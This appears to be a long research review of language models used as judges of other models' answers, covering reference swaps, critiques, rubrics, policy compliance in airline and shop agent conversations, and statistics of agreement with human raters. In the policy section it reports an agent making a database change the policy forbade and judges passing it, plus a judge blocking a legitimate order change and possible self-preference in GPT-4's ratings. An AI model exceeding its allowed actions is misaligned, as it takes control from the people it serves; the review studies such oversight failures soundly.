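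Several results suggest that the judges' knowledge caused these errors. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer, so the judges could follow a wrong reference if it matched what they would have answered. The drop was larger when the swapped name belonged to a famous person, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected the answer that matched the reference.

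Prompting helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, its drop on SciQ with random swaps shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before its verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points with random swaps, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible swaps. Reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more chance to notice that an absurd reference was wrong.

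Lee and colleagues say that larger models are no better at following a swapped reference, and call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their evidence supports the first claim for models that differ only in size. On SciQ, the drop grew from 44.3 to 49.3 points between the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3, but shrank from 48.0 to 41.1 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The claim of a fundamental limitation doesn't fit GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests (two kinds of swap on four datasets). The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also did much better than the ordinary version. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the reasoning version's drop with random swaps was only about 4 points smaller on SciQ, but 8 to 13 points smaller on the other three datasets. Some combination of size and training for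 reasoning may solve most of the problem, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The test scores judges on following the reference, which is different from grading correctly. If a real reference contains a mistake, a judge that departs from it may be right. Krumdick and colleagues found that wrong references made judges less accurate than no references, so a judge that follows references very closely needs carefully checked ones. A judge like GPT-4o may instead reject a correct reference that is newer than its training data.

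This also complicates the two-by-two design. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 receive the same reference and still disagree, GPT-4 may be better at using the reference, or it may be relying on its own knowledge instead. A researcher would need to include some swapped references to tell which, because neither model was among the 13 judges.

### Source passages

A judge given a source passage has to find the relevant part and decide whether it supports each claim. The passage can contain enough information for some kinds of verdict but not others.

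*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that retrieves passages from policies to answer students' questions. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning how well the retrieved passages support it. GPT-5.4 scored the answers using the same rubric, three worked examples and the retrieved passages.

| | Average from people | Average from GPT-5.4 | Cohen's kappa |
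|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

The averages for groundedness are almost the same, but the kappa of 0.400 shows that GPT-5.4 and the raters often differed on individual answers. On correctness, they agreed only slightly more than chance, and GPT-5.4 was more generous. The paper links this to earlier findings that model judges are lenient about accuracy. Another possible reason is that the chatbot may have retrieved the wrong passage for some questions. Its answer could then follow the passage faithfully and still be wrong, and a judge that saw only the passage would be unlikely to notice. These figures come from one run with one small answering model, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 performs as a judge in general.

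The decisive fact can also be cut from a source before the judge sees it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents on tau2-bench, a test in which they handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In some runs, GPT-4.1-mini checked the evidence before an agent could change the company's database. In one run, it blocked a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. The order record did confirm this, but only from character 950 onward, and the software had cut every message to 800 characters.

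GPT-4.1-mini's objection was reasonable given its input. In another conversation, the software dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so GPT-4.1-mini rejected valid requests for lack of proof. About 59% of the shop's database results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of the airline's. Im did not measure how many errors the cuts caused overall.

### Critiques

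A critique describes possible faults in an answer. The judge should check each one and lower the score only if it is valid. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques with both people and GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote the critiques, so the study doesn't show how a judge would use criticism from an expert.

The researchers collected 300 questions about climate change, including popular web searches and common myths. In September and October 2023, seven models answered each question in three or four sentences. GPT-4 then picked out the main points of each answer, suggested a Wikipedia article and selected the most relevant paragraphs. It used these paragraphs to criticise the answer's accuracy, specificity, completeness and treatment of uncertainty. It criticised style, clarity, language and tone without the paragraphs.

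Three people with relevant education rated each answer from 1 to 5 on all eight qualities. To use GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers gave it the question, the answer, the critique and the same statements that people had rated, such as "The answer is accurate." They sampled three ratings per answer to match the three people. They also had both people and GPT-4 rate GPT-4's answers without critiques:

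| Average rating of GPT-4's answers | People, no critique | People, critique | GPT-4, no critique | GPT-4, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.67 | 4.95 | 4.13 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.13 | 4.59 | 3.66 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 2.61 | 4.59 | 2.97 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.05 |

GPT-4 gave its own answers almost full marks for accuracy until it saw the critiques. Its accuracy rating then fell by 0.82 points, the same amount as people's did. Its ratings for style, clarity and language hardly changed, but its rating for tone fell from 4.77 to 3.88.

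People's ratings may have fallen partly because seeing critiques made them stricter in general. The raters in the "no critique" column had never seen critiques. Another group had seen critiques in earlier work but not for these answers, and its average accuracy rating was 3.86, much closer to the 3.67 from people who saw the critiques. Earlier prompts do not affect GPT-4's ratings, so its lower ratings must come from the critique in its current prompt, though either the facts in the critique or its negative tone could be the cause.

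A lower rating is an improvement only if the complaint is valid. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers, each with a known flaw, and gave them to human raters. A majority of the raters found 60% of the flaws without critiques and 77% with them. But every answer had a flaw, so the test could not measure how often a critique leads people to mark down a good answer. Some critiques were clearly unhelpful. One criticised an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change for leaving out ways to reduce their emissions. The researchers did not run this test with GPT-4 as the judge.

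GPT-4 agreed with people most when an answer was clearly bad. Both GPT-4 and people gave the oldest model, text-davinci-002, the lowest average scores for accuracy, specificity, style, clarity and language. Bulian and colleagues say that the agreement on this model held for all eight qualities, but in their averages, people ranked it second of the seven models for its treatment of uncertainty and GPT-4 ranked it last.

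When the models were closer in quality, GPT-4 ranked them differently from people. People rated Falcon-180B-Chat highest for accuracy (3.81), followed by GPT-4 (3.67). ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5, came fifth (3.48). The GPT-4 judge put ChatGPT first (4.18), GPT-4 second (4.13) and Falcon third (4.03). Bulian and colleagues found that the judge rated OpenAI's models more favorably than people did. For accuracy, this was true mainly of ChatGPT and GPT-4, since the judge rated two older OpenAI models lower than people did, one slightly and the other clearly. Self-preference may have contributed, and because GPT-4 also wrote the critiques, any such bias could have affected the ratings twice.

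### Rubrics

A rubric can settle questions of definition that general knowledge cannot, such as whether a think tank is a better source than a newspaper.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built a judge to rate the sources AI models cite when answering questions about the news. Experts in fields such as journalism and foreign policy explained how they assess sources, and the team turned their explanations into written standards. The judge puts each source into one of six categories (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal) and marks whether a state controls the outlet. A formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

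Two experts who had not helped write the standards applied them to about 150 new sources. They agreed well on the category (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.83) and moderately on state control (0.69). This check is useful before testing any model judge, because a model can't reliably match expert ratings if the experts interpret the rubric differently.

Goldfarb and colleagues then compared their judge with two that had no help from experts. They gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex a short description of the task and some examples, and each agent wrote its own rubric and revised it once. The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code.

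| Agreement with experts | Expert-guided judge | Codex's own rubric | Claude Code's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources (Cohen's kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Ranking whole responses by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

These differences are large, but they don't measure the effect of the rubric alone. The team had adjusted the expert-guided judge until it reproduced expert labels on about 230 other sources, while the two agents saw no labels. The experts' standards also determined which sources counted as bad, so the agents could lose points by using a different but reasonable definition. A fairer test would give an unadjusted judge only the experts' written standards. The team plans further experiments to separate these effects. Most of the team works at Forum AI, which builds such judges, so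 an independent replication would be valuable.

#### A legal exam

A judge given a rubric that describes a good answer may still lack the knowledge to recognise one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik each drafted a judgment on a case that the researchers had not seen beforehand. The official examiners marked the drafts by the same standards as human candidates' work, and none passed.

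GPT-4o also marked the drafts, using eight criteria that the researchers took from the examiners' documents. It could give up to 30 points for citing the right laws, 30 for analysing the facts, 20 for the structure of the judgment, 10 for the wording of the ruling, and 10 in total for legal language, vocabulary, clarity and style. Even with these criteria, GPT-4o's evaluations often differed from the examiners'.

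One probable reason is that the criteria differ in how much outside knowledge they require. A judge can assess vocabulary from the draft alone, but to decide whether the draft cites "existing, necessary and applicable laws", it must know which laws exist and apply to the case. The exam's multiple-choice part suggests that models had gaps in this knowledge. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, answered 72% of the 50 questions correctly without any legal texts. GPT-4o did not take that part, so its knowledge of Polish procurement law remains unclear. The trial was also too small to show how often such disagreements would occur.

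### Policy documents

A policy tells the judge what an agent may and may not do. The judge has to find the relevant rule, establish the facts and decide whether the agent followed the rule. In one of Im's airline conversations, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and a model judge passed it.

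Im ran 2,160 conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Two people then labelled 120 of them for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. In 11 conversations the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow. In another 55 the agent had done everything right. Three models judged the full conversations with and without the policy:

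| Judge | Policy in prompt | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two older models, which passed nearly all the forbidden changes either way. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, so random variation does not explain the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did respond to the policy, but it then marked most conversations as failures, whether they were good or bad. Im's counts show that Sol gave the right verdict on 78 of 108 conversations without the policy and only 66 with it. These were the 55 correct conversations and all 53 in which the agent either changed the database when it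 shouldn't have or failed to make a change it should have made.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes may be disagreements about what counts as following a policy. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) prints GPT-6 Sol's reasons for failing conversations that a similar customer-service test had scored as successful. In one, GPT-6 Sol wrote that the agent had made all three requested changes correctly, but failed it for repeatedly writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids. Im's annotators had agreed to ignore missteps that the agent corrected before the end of a conversation, and to judge compliance by the final result. If GPT-5.6 Sol read the policy as literally as GPT-6 Sol did, it would have failed many conversations that the annotators passed.

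The two annotators, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, found compliance hard to judge. After discussing their criteria and relabelling the conversations, they agreed on 74% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.306. Annotators from outside the organisation might have disagreed even more. Because of this disagreement, Im doesn't rank the judges on policy compliance. The 11 forbidden changes are better evidence, although there are few of them.

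A simple rule with no language model caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The rule had an advantage, because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether to expect a change, while the judges had to work that out from the policy. It also missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly because it could not tell whether an expected change had the right content or timing. Still, knowing whether to expect a change was more useful for catching forbidden changes than the whole policy was to GPT-4.1.

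### Why some material helps more than other material

No experiment has compared all these kinds of material on the same answers, so any general explanation is an inference from studies with different tasks and judges. Most likely, material helps when it contains the fact or definition that decides the verdict and the judge has little left to work out. Examples are a reference answer to a trivia question and a rule that classifies a state-run news agency as a "bad source". With the Polish exam criteria, the judge still has to identify the relevant law, and with an airline policy, it still has to work out how a rule applies to one customer's ticket.

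This explanation doesn't cover every failure. In the swapped-reference test, GPT-4o was given the decisive fact but often didn't use it, so the judge must also treat the material as authoritative. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the people labeling the answers also need to interpret a policy the same way as the judge. Otherwise, a judge that follows the text more closely can agree with them less.

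A further experiment on Im's conversations could test how much of GPT-4.1's difficulty lies in finding the right rule. One group of prompts would contain the whole policy, another only the clause that applies, and another a plain statement of whether the agent was allowed to make the change. GPT-4.1's main problem would be finding the rule if the clause alone corrected most of its errors, or applying the rule to the facts if only the plain statement did.

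## How agreement between a judge and people is measured

A judge and a group of people can agree by picking the same winner in each comparison, ranking answers or models in the same order, or giving the same overall score, such as the same win rate for the AI answers. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so the right measure depends on the research question.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

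Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people choose the same label:

percent agreement = items with the same label / all items

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and people would match if each chose labels at random while using each label as often as before. It equals the share of answers the judge gave each label times the share people gave the same label, summed over all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

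Suppose that people and a judge compare a human answer with an AI answer on 100 questions, with no ties. Both prefer the AI answer 80 times, and they agree on 74 questions. These invented totals allow only one set of counts:

| | Judge prefers AI | Judge prefers human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer AI | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| People prefer human | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Although overall agreement was 74%, the judge sided with people on only 7 of the 20 questions where they preferred the human answer, compared with 4 expected by chance. If the AI answers lost those 20 comparisons because they contained errors, the judge missed most of the errors.

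A judge that always picks the AI answer has a higher percent agreement, 80%. Its chance agreement is also 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so its kappa is zero.

The first judge also gives the AI answers a win rate of 80%, the same as people do, because its 13 mistakes in each direction cancel out. A researcher who compared only the win rates would not notice these mistakes.

Kappa depends on how evenly the judge and people use the labels. If both had preferred the AI answer half the time and still agreed on 74% of questions, kappa would be 0.48. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside kappa because kappa can be low or unstable when one label dominates, even if the judges usually match. If a study compares a judge with both experts and a crowd, and the crowd prefers the AI answers much more often than the experts do,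 the judge's two kappas are not directly comparable. Printing the full table of counts avoids this problem. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 questions, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.46 for the kappa of 0.19.

#### Ties

Percent agreement and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a percent agreement of 84.9%. Percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, a gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

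The gap between Norman and colleagues' 84.9% agreement and their kappa of 0.51 likely arises because their percent agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. They assume that the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) are about equally common, which makes chance agreement one third, so 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to about 67% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

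GPT-3.5 gives ties more often than GPT-4, so leaving ties out would remove different questions for each judge. Treating a tie as a third label and calculating everything on the full set of questions is safer.

### Other measures of agreement

Scott's pi has the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the label shares of the judge and people combined. It is suitable when a difference in how often they use each label should itself count as disagreement. For the judge that always picks the AI answer, the combined shares are 90% and 10%, so chance agreement is 0.82 and pi is −0.11.

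Krippendorff's alpha is suitable when there are more than two raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the labels are points on a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as smaller than the disagreement between a 1 and a 5.

Rank correlation is suitable when only the order of items matters. Spearman's rho compares the positions of items in two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither changes if a judge adds a point to every score. The two-judge design compares only two sides, human and AI, so rank correlation is useful mainly for scores of individual answers.

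| Question | Suitable measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do they pick the same winner? | Percent agreement together with kappa, pi or alpha | Whether the disagreements lean to one side |
| Do they produce the same ranking? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Do they give the same score level? | Difference in average score or win rate | Errors on individual items that cancel out |

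These measures show how well a judge agrees with people only if a researcher compares its scores with human scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made five judges agree more with each other but not with people. Bias can also make a judge agree with itself. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992 out of 1) but favoured one answer position about 69% of the time.

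### High agreement with the wrong scores

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people hardly disagree, so that any disagreement between a judge and people would come from the judge's errors. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA: Llama 2 in three sizes and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version, and GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven model judges and two text-matching rules then marked every answer correct or incorrect. The model judges had the reference answers in their prompts. One of the rules, "contains", accepts an answer if it includes a reference answer word for word. In a check on 1,200 answers, each of three people agreed with the group's majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

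The models are now old, but the results show clearly how the measures come apart. These are the percentages of answers that people and four of the judges marked correct, for five of the nine models:

| Answering model | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | "Contains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 62.5 | 60.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 56.5 | 59.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 46.3 |
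| Llama 2 70B, base | 83.8 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 60.8 | 56.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 70.0 |

Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but it scored all nine models too high, by 6 to 26 points. Its Scott's pi of 0.59 was a better sign of this problem than its percent agreement. Only GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had a pi in the high 0.80s, and even their scores could be off by about 5 points.

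A judge can agree with people on most answers and still give a score 10 to 20 points away from theirs, because its disagreements may all go in the same direction. If a judge wrongly accepts 15% of the answers and wrongly rejects none, it agrees with people 85% of the time and overstates the score by 15 points. If it made equal numbers of both mistakes, its score would match the human score. The gap can't be larger than the share of disagreements, so the gaps of more than 10 points that Thakur and colleagues report for judges with over 90% agreement are impossible if both figures cover the same answers.

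Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an earlier version of the study, then switched to Scott's pi. When a judge is more lenient than people, that leniency changes the chance agreement used to calculate kappa, so it doesn't count fully as disagreement. An appendix labels Cohen's formula for chance agreement as Scott's, so it's unclear which measure they calculated. The difference would be small for most of these judges.

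Ranking the nine models was much easier than scoring them. The "contains" rule scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.98 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B. With so few models, these small differences mean little. The rule was crude, but its errors were consistent enough that it could still be used to find the best model, although not to measure how often that model was right.

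### The human ceiling

A low kappa may reflect the task more than the judge. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that chance-corrected agreement among three experts was only 0.49 on a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, so the best judges may have little room left to improve on that set. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.27 and 0.88.

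The human ceiling is how well one person matches the rest of the group. To calculate it, a researcher leaves out one rater, compares that rater with the average or majority of the others, and repeats this for every rater. Comparing raters in pairs usually gives a lower figure, as with the MT-Bench votes, so a judge's agreement with the group average should be compared with the leave-one-out figure.

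Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) calculated both in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*. Eight experts rated 80 summaries of biomedical abstracts from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, without knowing which of four models had written each one. The judge's score was the median of the scores given by three models from different companies.

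| Spearman correlation, average of the four qualities | |
|---|---|
| Judge with the experts | 0.87 |
| One expert with the average of the others | 0.82 |
| One expert with another expert | 0.76 |

The judge's correlation exceeded the ceiling, but Baumgärtel and colleagues don't conclude that the judge was more reliable than a person. They attribute its lead to taking the median of three models' scores, which evened out the models' errors, while each expert was assessed individually. A fairer comparison would use the average of three experts. If every pair of experts correlated at 0.76, that average would correlate with the average of the other five at about 0.92, higher than the judge's figure.

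The choice of summaries also made high correlations easy to get. Two of the four models were among the best of the 62 in the study, with average coherence ratings of about 4.8, and two were among the worst, with ratings of about 2.1 and 3.2. A judge could get a high correlation just by telling good summaries from bad ones. Agreement was much lower among summaries by the same model.

The judge also did not separate the four qualities. Its coherence score, for example, should match the experts' coherence ratings better than their ratings of fluency or relevance. On average, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the experts' ratings of the same quality and 0.85 with their ratings of the other qualities, so it was in effect giving one overall grade four times. A study that asks its judges for separate accuracy and style scores should run the same check, since a judge of this kind can't show whether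 an answer lost on accuracy or on style.

#### A judge that correlates better than people do

In *EuroExec* (August 2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues reported a similar result on a harder task. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. Two experts ranked six models' answers to each question, and DeepSeek V4-Pro ranked the same answers.

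The two experts' rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.34 with each other. The judge's rankings had a tau of 0.47 with those of individual experts and 0.54 with the two experts' average. The judge also had the higher correlation when the rankings came from rubric scores or checklists.

Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the judge represents the average expert better than another expert does. They call the stronger correlation an artifact of the judge's more extreme scores. On the rubric, the judge's average scores for the six models ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14.

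That explanation is incomplete because Kendall's tau depends only on order, so doubling the distance between all of a judge's scores would not change it. But the extreme averages could result from something that does raise tau. If the judge ranks the generally stronger models highest on question after question, its averages spread out and its rankings follow the experts' overall tendency. It would then agree fairly well with each expert while missing the questions on which a strong model did badly. A researcher could test this by ranking the six models in the same order for all 413 questions and calculating that ranking's tau with the experts. If the fixed ranking did about as well as the judge, the judge would be adding little by reading the answers.

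### The Alternative Annotator Test

A correlation or kappa doesn't say whether it is high enough to stop using people. The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no answer to that question. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, preferably 50 to 100 of them, and the judge's labels for those items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, calculate how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the person left out matches them. For labels, this is the share of the remaining people who chose the same one. For scores, it is based on the distance from theirs.
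2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more than a model. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
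4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that a judge and an expert match the other experts equally well on 65 of 100 items, the judge does better on 15, and the expert does better on 20. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, the judge has to beat 0.65, and it does so significantly (p is about 0.007). With the allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, it has to beat 0.75, and the same result isn't significant (p is about 0.2).

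A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person. The test is also easiest to pass where people are most reliable, because the judge gets the largest allowance when it is compared with experts. The size of the allowance largely determines whether a judge passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four judges, nearly all of them failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. Researchers should set the allowance in advance and explain their choice.

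Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some prompt. On MT-Bench, none of the six models passed with a plain prompt, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. The MT-Bench sample had only about two experts per comparison, so leaving one out often left a single person to compare with, and the test had little power to detect a good judge.

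#### When different people rate different items

The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which rules out most crowd panels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this many times on resampled items. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and the judge may lower alpha by at most 0.04.

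One study tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35.3%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though trying up to five prompts gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing for 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every text judge passed for a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed for a set about persuasion.

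One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began passing when alpha among people fell below 0.1, because such a judge could hardly make the agreement worse. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that threshold, so a study of preferences needs to check agreement among its raters before using the test.

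#### Testing the two judges

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stand in for different readers, and agreement with one group doesn't imply agreement with the other, so each model needs its own test. GPT-4's scores should agree with those of experts, and GPT-3.5's with those of people who don't know the field. GPT-3.5 would be a poor stand-in for those people if it matched the experts just as well.

If a study can afford only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and recruiting non-experts to compare with the judge. The test then shows whether the judge's labels or a non-expert's are closer to the expert's. Running it once with GPT-4 and once with GPT-3.5 would compare both judges with the non-experts on the same scale, although every result would depend on one expert's opinion.

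## How judges compare with expert raters

Model judges have agreed with people trained in the field about as well as those people agreed with each other in macroeconomics and contract law, but not in dietetics, mental health or the grading of quiz questions. None of the four main studies used GPT-3.5 as a judge, so their results are more relevant to the informed judge in the two-judge design than to the uninformed one.

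### Ranking exam answers

Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, ran the experiment nearest to the two-judge design. They collected 517 short answers, written in German, from undergraduates in a macroeconomics course at the University of Passau. The students answered six questions, such as how Africa's high population growth affects the level and growth of its domestic product. (According to the sample solution, the capital stock is spread over more people, which lowers output per person, but total output rises.)

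For each question, the researchers drew ten sets of five answers. In 39 of the 60 sets, they replaced one student answer with an answer by GPT-3.5, varying the information they gave it so that its answers differed in quality. GPT-4 and three human examiners then ranked each set from best to worst, without being told that GPT-3.5 had written some of the answers. The examiners were student assistants who had passed the course with high marks and were qualified to correct its exams. All four raters had the same instructions and sample solution, so GPT-4 was informed by its prompt as well as by any economics it had learned in training.

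GPT-4 agreed with the examiners as well as they agreed with each other. On weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, the three pairs of examiners scored 0.648, 0.670 and 0.742, an average of 0.687. GPT-4 scored 0.685, 0.688 and 0.700 with the same three people, an average of 0.691. Replacing each examiner in turn with GPT-4 did not significantly change agreement among the three raters. The researchers read higher agreement as a sign that the rankings are closer to the truth, which holds only if GPT-4 and the examiners don't make the same mistakes.

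The raters also gave each answer points, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on this task. Its scores correlated with the examiners' scores at 0.812 on average, compared with 0.847 among the examiners, and it scored more generously than any of them. When GPT-4 scored one answer at a time instead of five together, the correlation rose to 0.842, which was no longer significantly lower than the correlation among the examiners.

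To test for favouritism, Al Zubaer and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5's answers higher than the examiners' own rankings would predict. The estimate pointed slightly towards favouritism but was not statistically significant. With only 39 such answers, the margin of error was wide enough to include a bias as large as the effect of all three examiners ranking an answer about half a place higher. The test makes strong favouritism unlikely but can't exclude a mild form.

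Al Zubaer and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a professor, an expert student assistant or a non-expert student assistant, or gave it no role, and its agreement with the examiners barely changed. Telling GPT-4 that it is not an expert evidently did not make it grade like someone who doesn't know the subject, at least with the sample solution in its prompt. A weaker model may be a more realistic uninformed judge. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite an essay-scoring study by Tate and colleagues in which agreement fell when GPT-3.5 replaced a human rater.

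The questions in the Passau study each had one correct solution, so the result may not carry over to questions with several good answers.

### Contract law

Many questions in law have several good answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions like those students ask in office hours. The researchers selected 40, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypotheticals, and policy. One hypothetical concerned a person who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then tries to revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway there.

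Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra material and NotebookLM with access to the casebook, answered all 40 questions at a similar length. The professors then made 2,918 blinded comparisons, none involving their own answers. In each, they picked the answer they would rather give to a student, and ties were not allowed.

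In comparisons between a professor's answer and an AI answer, the AI answer won 75.33% of the time on average. All 16 professors chose the AI answers more often than not, and the lowest rate was 56%. On average, they flagged 12.06% of their colleagues' answers and 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to learning. Professors whose own answers did well showed no clear tendency to judge the AI answers more harshly.

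The professors wrote quickly and from memory, so the result does not show that AI would beat answers they had prepared carefully. Longer answers also tended to win, but length and six other measures of style, such as readability and confidence of tone, explained only part of the AI systems' advantage.

#### Did the professors share a standard?

When two professors compared the same Gemini answer with the same human one, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. Agreement was higher than the minimum possible given Gemini's win rate, so Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors shared a professional standard beyond a general preference for the AI answers.

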